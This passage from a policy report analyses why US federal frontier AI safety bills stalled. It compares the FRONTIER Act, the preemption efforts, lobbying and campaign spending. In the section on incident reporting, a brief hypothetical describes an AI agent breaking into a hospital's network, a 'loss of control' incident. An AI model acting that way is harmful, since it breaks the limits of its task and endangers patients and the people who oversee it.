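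House Republican leaders tried again in November to override state AI laws, using the fiscal 2026 defense bill, and ARI opposed this too. Four days after negotiators published a final text without preemption, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband funds.

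ARI criticized the order. The opponents Lau and colleagues quoted were political figures from both parties and groups that work on civil rights, consumer protection and digital rights. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union noted that Congress had already rejected the idea twice.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure can influence state legislators. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator in the Republican primary. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced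 its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. Colorado's legislators had been arguing about revisions since before the order, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, between the two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. It would let companies ask the White House science office for relief from existing federal regulations, rather than add federal duties for AI developers. A company would have to describe its product's risks and how it planned to limit them. Companies could renew the two-year waivers for up to ten years in total. The office would report to Congress on the waivers so lawmakers could consider changing the rules permanently.

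Cruz's bill would not override state laws, but he presented it as the first part of a plan that also called for overriding them. The bill would matter most in regulated fields. A company selling diagnostic software, for example, might ask for relief from a medical device rule. Few federal regulations deal specifically with frontier models, so their developers would have little reason to request waivers. But if Congress passed a testing law and an agency wrote regulations under it, developers might ask for waivers from those.

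### Did the fight displace the groups' own bills?

Fighting a moratorium probably took some staff time away from promoting testing bills, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Lobbying reports don't divide an organization's spending by bill, and none of the six safety groups is known to have said that it gave up a bill to fight preemption.

The groups kept up some of their other work. ARI and Encode endorsed Grassley's whistleblower bill in May 2025, the month the House passed the moratorium. ARI welcomed the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill that September, and it claims to have influenced three sections of the defense bill that nearly included preemption. But an endorsement takes much less effort than a campaign, so these examples don't show that the groups pushed their own bills as hard as they otherwise would have.

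In the clearest known example of resources going into this fight, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June 2026 urging Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan was then writing one of the most ambitious frontier AI bills in Congress, so ARI was spending money to change a safety bill as well as to defend state laws.

### The Great American AI Act

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released their 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Its strictest duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was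 in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, including the three frontier laws, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Both the override and the federal transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have had a reason to help renew the safety rules, because letting both expire would have ended their protection from state laws.

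ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill would turn a floor "into a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter" in the *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

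The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, which may have left the testing institute, CAISI, worse off. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The bill that went to the House Science Committee had one fifth of that amount.

### The FRONTIER Act

The frontier safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

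| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
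| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Have a licensed outside organization judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A laboratory that had spent $4 billion but sold almost nothing would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety plan or an audit, because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. The company from earlier sections that trained a dangerous model with only 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the bill. The Commerce Department could not bring it in, because the department could only raise the thresholds.

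#### Safety plans and audits

A safety plan would have to explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It would also have to cover decisions about internal use, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) largely does not address. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans.

The yearly audit of large developers would check whether a company followed its own plan. Outside organizations would have the harder task of judging whether very large developers' plans and safeguards were good enough. They would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

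Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk well, so assessors could reach almost any answer by changing their estimates.

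The company would hire its own assessor. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and the department would have to revoke the license of any assessor that approved inadequate safeguards. But people harmed in a catastrophe that an assessor failed to foresee could sue the assessor only for willful misconduct. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this system to writing detailed technical standards into law, because outside organizations can update their methods as models change. King calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI.

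#### Incident reports and emergency orders

Developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. In the earlier example of an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network, a developer that discovered the break-in on 1 March 2027 would have until 4 March. The duty would apply only if the break-in counted as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define, or met another part of the definition of a serious incident, such as causing more than $1 billion in damage.

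S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act sets that amount as the maximum for most violations. State attorneys general could sue to collect the fine, so states would still help enforce the law even where they lost the power to write rules.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger remained. After being served with a provisional order, the company would have 10 days to request a hearing and would get a decision within 40 days of service. Courts could review a final order, but before it was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges.

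Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the president or any agency to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, though an administration could still act by giving a different reason.

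#### What states would lose

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate companies that use AI. This override is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

California could dispute the word "new" by arguing that a law passed in 2025 creates no new duties. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

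The override also covers far more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, with no compute threshold. A state could not require the company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to undergo an audit for catastrophic risks, even though the federal bill would not require one either. For that company, the FRONTIER Act would work like a permanent moratorium. Congress could fix this by limiting the override to developers that have the matching federal duty.

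#### How the groups responded

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called it "the strongest AI safety proposal to date" but still wanted changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic, publishing *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

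The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees. After the Hugging Face attack, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called for a markup in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). At a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena). By early December there was no sign that either committee had acted.

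### One national rule or state experiments

A frontier model is the same product in every state, so one large state's law can in practice govern the whole country. Supporters of a national standard think Congress should set the rules for the country instead. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also warns that states may define AI products differently. He says following inconsistent rules is especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

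CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on his assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These numbers support a broad override better than the narrower one in the FRONTIER Act, because Trahan's office names only three laws as targets and the companies with the heaviest duties under the Act can easily afford lawyers.

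Fiefia, the Utah legislator, calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can build on. There is some evidence for this. According to Hendrix, lawyers at DLA Piper concluded that the June draft drew on the three states' frontier laws. State experiments are less useful for rare catastrophes, since a state may never find out whether its rule prevented one, and an epidemic would not stop at its border. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

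The better argument for keeping state frontier laws is that they already exist, while Congress has enacted no equivalent. States can also amend their laws sooner if a new danger appears. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said on 1 December, criticizing the length of the proposed federal override. The June draft set a three-year limit, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would restrict states indefinitely.

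### Trahan's revised outline

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would make its standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

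| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those on how developers build models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| Override expires | After three years | Never | — |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | More incidents covered |
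| AI that helps build AI | — | No separate audit duty | New disclosure and audit duties |

If federal law set a floor of yearly audits, a state rule requiring them every six months would survive, but other state laws would be harder to compare with the federal standard. If a state required an audit only every two years but let its inspectors block the release of a dangerous model, a court or an agency would have to decide whether that law was more or less protective than a yearly audit with no such power. The final text could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a separate comparison for each duty, in which case the state might lose its audit schedule but keep its power to block a release.

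The revision addresses ARI's complaint about a ceiling, but it offers companies much less in return for federal regulation, because they would have to meet a national minimum and could still have to follow stricter rules in California or New York. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill in July, and the change to a floor gives it less reason to support the bill.

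Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She could do that in a Democratic House, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lieu, the incoming caucus chair, said he would reject a federal standard that states could not exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting his own testing and audit bill, which would let states set stricter rules.

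## Why the bills stalled: testing the explanations

Most bills in Congress fail, so before looking for special causes, it helps to know how many of these bills would be expected to pass at the usual rate.

### The base rate

Members of the 118th Congress introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law. That figure is the sum of the yearly tables in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The National Archives' *118th Congress* numbers the resulting laws up to 274, or about 1.7 percent of the measures introduced. In the 119th Congress, members had introduced 16,823 measures and enacted 120, or 0.7 percent, by 2 October 2026, according to MundoNow's *US Congress on Track to Be Least Productive* (2026).

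Nine bills make a reasonable test set: four from the 118th Congress on accountability, the federal testing institute and incident reports, and five from 2025 on whistleblowers, chips, testing and liability. Two of the 2025 bills had companions, so the nine account for four bill numbers in the 118th Congress and seven in the 119th. If each numbered bill had the average chance of becoming law in its Congress, the expected number of laws would be 4 × 0.0166 + 7 × 0.0071, or about 0.12, and the chance of no law would be 89 percent. Even at the higher rate of 1.66 percent, it would take about 60 bills to expect one law.

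One weakness of this sum is that the 119th Congress isn't over, and a Congress can pass many of its laws in its last weeks. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counts only 106 laws for the 118th Congress before its election break, so 168 of its 274 came afterward. A similar rush this winter would raise the current rate to about 1.7 percent and the expected number of laws from the set to about 0.19.

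The average also mixes very different kinds of bills. Many are gestures that their sponsors don't expect to pass, so the average understates the chances of a serious bipartisan bill. But new policy passes less often than the total number of laws suggests. Of the 121 laws that Pew Research Center counted by mid-October, 12 were ceremonial and 24 reversed federal regulations or a local law in Washington, D.C.

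Bills that clear a committee need a stricter test. Committees in the 118th Congress reported about 1,450 bills, roughly five for every law. This ratio is crude because some laws skip committee and some bills count twice. At that rate, four bills, the number that won committee approval in 2024, would produce about 0.75 laws on average, with a 43 percent chance of none. The bills' fates were also linked, since the same senator could hold up several of them. It was mildly disappointing, but not strange, that none of the four became law.

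Finally, counting bill numbers misses provisions that are added to other bills. In December 2024, congressional leaders filled a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages with unrelated legislation, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The nuclear policy statement in the fiscal 2025 defense act is also missing from the count, and the Chip Security Act would be too if it became law the same way.

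Very few AI bills of any kind have become law on their own. In June 2026, Steptoe's tracker, which covers only selected bills, listed one enacted in the 119th Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The base rate makes failure unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why some bills got much further than others.

### Committee chairs

If hostile chairs were the main obstacle, bills would stop before markup in unfriendly committees and advance in friendly ones.

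| Committee and chair | Bill | Result in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, 2024, Cantwell (D) | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act; Future of AI Innovation Act | Approved both |
| House Science, 2024, Lucas (R) | AI Advancement and Reliability Act; AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Approved both |
| House Foreign Affairs, 2026, Mast (R) | Chip Security Act | Approved 42–0 |
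| Senate Banking, 2025–26, Scott (R) | Chip Security Act | No markup known; Scott cleared it for the defense bill |
| Senate Commerce, 2025–26, Cruz (R) | AI Risk Evaluation Act; RISE Act | No markup known |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, 2025–26, Cassidy (R) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No markup known |
| Senate Judiciary, 2025–26, Grassley (R) | AI LEAD Act | No markup known |

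Five of the nine bills cleared a committee, so at most four stalled because a chair wouldn't schedule them. That explanation fits the Risk Evaluation Act best, because Cruz preferred light federal rules and controlled the bill's only route to the Senate floor. The RISE Act is a poor fit because it stalled in the same committee even though a Republican wrote it and it would have protected developers from lawsuits.

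The chair's party doesn't explain the pattern, since Republican chairs in the House moved bills in both Congresses. A chair's general sympathy for AI safety doesn't explain it either. Grassley sponsored the whistleblower bill but could not get it a markup in Cassidy's committee, and the AI LEAD Act waited in Grassley's own committee. Outsiders can't tell whether a chair who never schedules a bill opposes it or just has other priorities.

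The four bills of 2024 also show that a committee chair's support does not guarantee passage. Cantwell wrote one of the two bills that her committee approved, but both died.

### The White House

A veto threat usually takes effect early, when congressional leaders decide not to spend time on a bill. If veto threats were decisive, safety bills should have done better under Biden than under Trump, and the bills Trump tolerated should have done better than the ones he disliked.

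The chip bills fit the prediction about Trump. The White House backed Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and negotiators dropped the act. In 2026 the White House had less reason to resist a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, and that ban was among the measures cleared for the defense bill. The talks on Thune and Klobuchar's revised bill also fit. In mid-September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported, and within about two weeks the talks had stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before Trump's remarks that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

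The prospect of a veto doesn't explain why the 2024 bills stalled. Biden's administration had created the institute that two of them would have written into law, so it had little reason to veto them. The explanation also fits poorly with the institute's 2026 bill, which hadn't reached the House floor by mid-September even though Trump's Commerce Department had renamed the office and kept it running. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had already spent almost a year in committee when Trump made his remarks.

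Presidential support wasn't enough either. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and it didn't. White House opposition explains the 2025 chip fight and probably the collapse of the Senate talks in 2026, but little of what happened before then.

### Industry lobbying

Companies are likely to fight hardest against bills that cost them money. If lobbying decided the outcome, those bills would stall and bills the companies liked would pass.

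Lobbying spending certainly grew. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are comparable because both companies report under the definition in the federal lobbying law, while Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code. A dash marks a year for which this report has no reliable figure, including 2025 for OpenAI, where press reports conflict.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
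| OpenAI | $380,000 | — | — | $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | — | $3.1 million | $5.64 million |
| Nvidia (tax definition) | — | $640,000 | $6 million | $6.04 million |

Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about 16 times as much on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2023. The 2023 figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* for OpenAI and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* for Anthropic. The 2026 totals add the half-year figures in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* to the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which also gives the Nvidia series.

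OpenAI and Anthropic still spend little on lobbying compared with the older technology companies. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in their record third quarter of 2026. The political reform group Issue One counted $20 million for 11 technology companies in the first three months of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including taxes, privacy and competition. Bloomberg Government tried to isolate AI lobbying and found that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure includes work for clients who wanted government contracts or subsidies.

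Nobody appears to have published a matching total for the six safety groups. The closest figure is Williams's rough estimate of $20 million a year for AI safety advocacy, and Williams's margin of error puts it between $8 million and $120 million. Advocacy also includes research, events and public campaigns that don't count as lobbying under the law, so dividing the companies' totals by this number would be meaningless. The companies very probably spent more on lobbying in the legal sense, but how much more is unknown.

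The companies also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic endorsed the House institute bill in 2024 and later asked Congress for mandatory testing, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he said, according to Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's lobbying money may support a safety bill, and its lobbying filing doesn't show which side the company took.

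#### Which bills fit

The GAIN AI Act fits the lobbying explanation best, because Nvidia campaigned openly against the bill and Congress did not pass it. But the White House sided with Nvidia, so lobbying may not fully explain the outcome.

A year later, Nvidia was spending at least as much on lobbying. Its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was its highest on record, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), but Scott still cleared three chip bills in December. If those bills stay in the final defense bill, that will suggest that Nvidia's money mattered less in 2025 than its allies did.

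Several other bills contradict the prediction. The largest AI companies supported the institute bills, which failed. DNA suppliers endorsed the gene synthesis bill, but it didn't advance. The RISE Act offered developers immunity and never got a markup. The Senate rejected preemption 99 to 1, though many technology companies wanted it. These cases suggest that lobbying works better for blocking a bill than for passing one, since an opponent needs to stop a bill at only one stage. Lobbying could still explain why S. 2938 got no markup, but no public evidence ties a company's lobbying to that outcome.

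### Campaign money

Companies and donors can also influence Congress through elections. The main group on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The main group on the other side is Public First, whose co-founder Brad Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

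| | Leading the Future | Public First and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, as reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million (Public First Action only) |
| Spent on primaries, filings to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general elections, filings to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First only) |
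| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 (Public First only) |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the fundraising totals. The October figures are CNBC's count of federal filings, summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They are the best basis for comparison because they use one definition for both sides. The final totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own number, which may include spending that the filings don't cover.

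The safety-aligned side spent slightly more on candidates. But Anthropic supplied half of Public First Action's money, so the spending wasn't a contest between industry and its critics.

Win counts are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Its most expensive success was in a New York primary, where it spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the author of the state's frontier AI law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost 39 percent to 35. One race isn't enough to tell whether the attack ads decided the result. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

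The main problem with campaign money as an explanation is timing. Leading the Future was created in August 2025, seven months after the bills of the 118th Congress had died. Almost all of its spending came in 2026, when the 2025 bills were already in committee. Fear of the network may have discouraged some members from pushing those bills in an election year, but campaign filings wouldn't show that. Those members may also have feared voters more. Two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members would worry more about those voters than about pro-AI money, according to NDTV Profit.

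### Floor time and the need for near-unanimity

The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill in seconds, but a disputed one can take days of floor time. If the bills stalled for lack of floor time, they should have cleared committee and then waited, a single objection should have been enough to stop them, and those that passed should have been small or attached to a larger bill.

Most of the bills that left committee fit this pattern. According to the Congressional Record, 500 measures were on the Senate's calendar when the 118th Congress ended. The Senate met on 176 days in 2024, and at that pace, one day per measure would have taken almost three years. Thune and Klobuchar's bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act were among the 500. Cruz's objection stopped the Section 230 bill of 2023 from passing by unanimous consent, and Grassley's request to pass the whistleblower bill the same way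 failed in 2026. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which requires nothing of law-abiding chipmakers, did pass the Senate by unanimous consent.

Congress has also become slower in general, so AI bills had to compete with more measures for less time. From the late 1980s to 2008, Congresses enacted an average of 306 substantive laws before Election Day, according to Pew Research Center. The 118th enacted 84, and the 119th enacted 109. Members also introduce more measures than they used to. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, which also counts simple resolutions, lists 10,964 for 2009–10 and 19,315 for 2023–24.

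The lame-duck session of 2026 is even tighter. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and Democrats have little reason to compromise because they will control both chambers in January. NPR's *Congress is coming back to Washington. Here's what to expect* (2026) also warned of possible attendance problems after the Republicans' demoralizing election results.

But congressional leaders have found time for some AI bills. By June 2026 the House had passed two on AI training for small businesses, and the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, joined 106 colleagues in asking Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," he said, according to Saxena. Johnson could have scheduled the testing institute's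 bill, which had passed committee 29 to 0, so a lack of floor time can't fully explain the delay.

In the Senate, the need for 60 votes is a harder limit than the calendar. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, cited it to argue that advocates need a broad coalition. That argument serves his group, which would like weaker bills, but it is correct, because Democrats will be four votes short next year even if they all agree.

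This explanation covers all four bills that died in 2024 and the 2026 institute bill. It doesn't directly cover the four that never left committee. But a chair may skip a markup because the bill has no chance on the floor, in which case scarce floor time has stopped the bill in committee, where its effect is hard to see.

### Faults in the bills and the groups' strategy

Some of the bills had serious defects. For example, the Risk Evaluation Act did not define the duty to "participate", and the AI LEAD Act applied to past harm. But these defects do not seem to explain why the bills stalled, because opponents did not use them to defeat the bills at markup, and bills with fewer defects did not pass either.

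No committee took up either bill, so members never voted on the faults. Committees routinely fix bad drafting when they want a bill. The Chip Security Act as introduced had an unrealistic deadline and no waiver, but Huizenga's substitute passed unanimously after months of negotiation. The Senate Commerce Committee likewise fixed the definition of "significant risk" in Thune and Klobuchar's bill. A fairly clean draft doesn't make a committee want a bill, though. The whistleblower bill reused language that courts have interpreted for decades and still got no vote.

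Timing was a worse mistake than drafting. Romney, not the safety groups, chose to wait until his last days in the Senate to introduce his bill, but the groups that praised it had no obvious sponsor to take it over. The Center for AI Policy put much of its effort into a licensing bill that no member introduced. ARI's ads aimed at Trahan may have been sensible, since her later outline moved toward ARI's position, but they also show how hard it was for the movement to unite behind one bill.

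The evidence that strategy was to blame comes mostly from the efforts where the groups did better. Encode helped shape a defense bill provision that became law, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued for chip tracking by appealing to Republicans' existing concerns about China. Starting with narrow, familiar problems like these, instead of licensing and general testing, would probably have helped the groups get something enacted. It is less clear that this would have led to the laws they most wanted, because no narrow success has yet led Congress to require testing of commercial models.

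### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act had

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, shows that the same Congress could regulate some uses of AI. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Cruz and Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, sponsored it.

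The act had several advantages that the frontier bills lacked. Teenage girls and their parents could tell members exactly what had happened to them. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Its Senate sponsor chaired the Commerce Committee, and no senator objected when he asked for unanimous consent. The duty on platforms was also easy to understand, whereas a member voting on S. 2938 would have had to form a view on training compute and loss of control.

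Because the measure had all these advantages at once, the comparison can't show which one mattered most. It does show that Cruz would let at least one AI rule pass and that Trump would sign one. It also shows the value of trying again, since the measure had been dropped from the December 2024 spending package.

Identifiable victims aren't enough by themselves to get a bill passed. The DEFIANCE Act concerns the same kind of victim and had passed only the Senate by June 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, which would require age checks for AI chatbots, was still listed as introduced. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, the frontier bills also had an identifiable victim, but it was a technology company and nobody was hurt. The attack brought new bills and serious talks in the Senate within weeks, but no law.

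### Was Congress right to wait?

All of these explanations treat the stalled bills as a failure. Some people think Congress did the right thing, even if by accident.

The best argument against the bills is that lawmakers in 2023 knew too little to write good rules. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline used GPT-4 as its example of a model that needed a license, and ordinary products soon surpassed it. A law built around that standard might have required licenses for hundreds of harmless models, and Congress seldom repeals bad laws. Rand Paul made a similar point when he blocked Kennedy's shutdown bill and asked for a study first. Others, including the former FTC official Aaron Rieke, would start from existing law, and people injured by a product can already sue under state law. No AI catastrophe occurred while the bills of 2023 and 2024 were pending, so the delay caused no visible harm of that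 kind.

That last point proves little, because a rule against rare disasters would seem unnecessary in most years even if it were worth having. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to half a percent. Even without the rule, the chance of getting through three years safely would be 97 percent.

The argument for waiting because the risks are uncertain is stronger, but it fits some bills better than others. Waiting makes sense when lawmakers learn something in the meantime, and several of the stalled bills were mainly meant to produce information. The institute bills would have paid for better tests, the 2024 incident bill would have collected reports, and S. 2938 would have given the government access to the models. Someone who thinks the risks are uncertain has a reason to support at least the cheaper of these bills. Existing law also has known gaps. An employee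 who reports a danger that breaks no law has little protection, and state product liability law can't stop a release or cover the cost of an epidemic.

So the case for waiting is a good argument against the 2023 licensing outline, because nobody then had reliable tests to justify refusing a license. It is a much weaker argument against protecting whistleblowers or giving the testing institute a legal basis, since those measures would have left developers free to release any model and Congress could easily have corrected them later.
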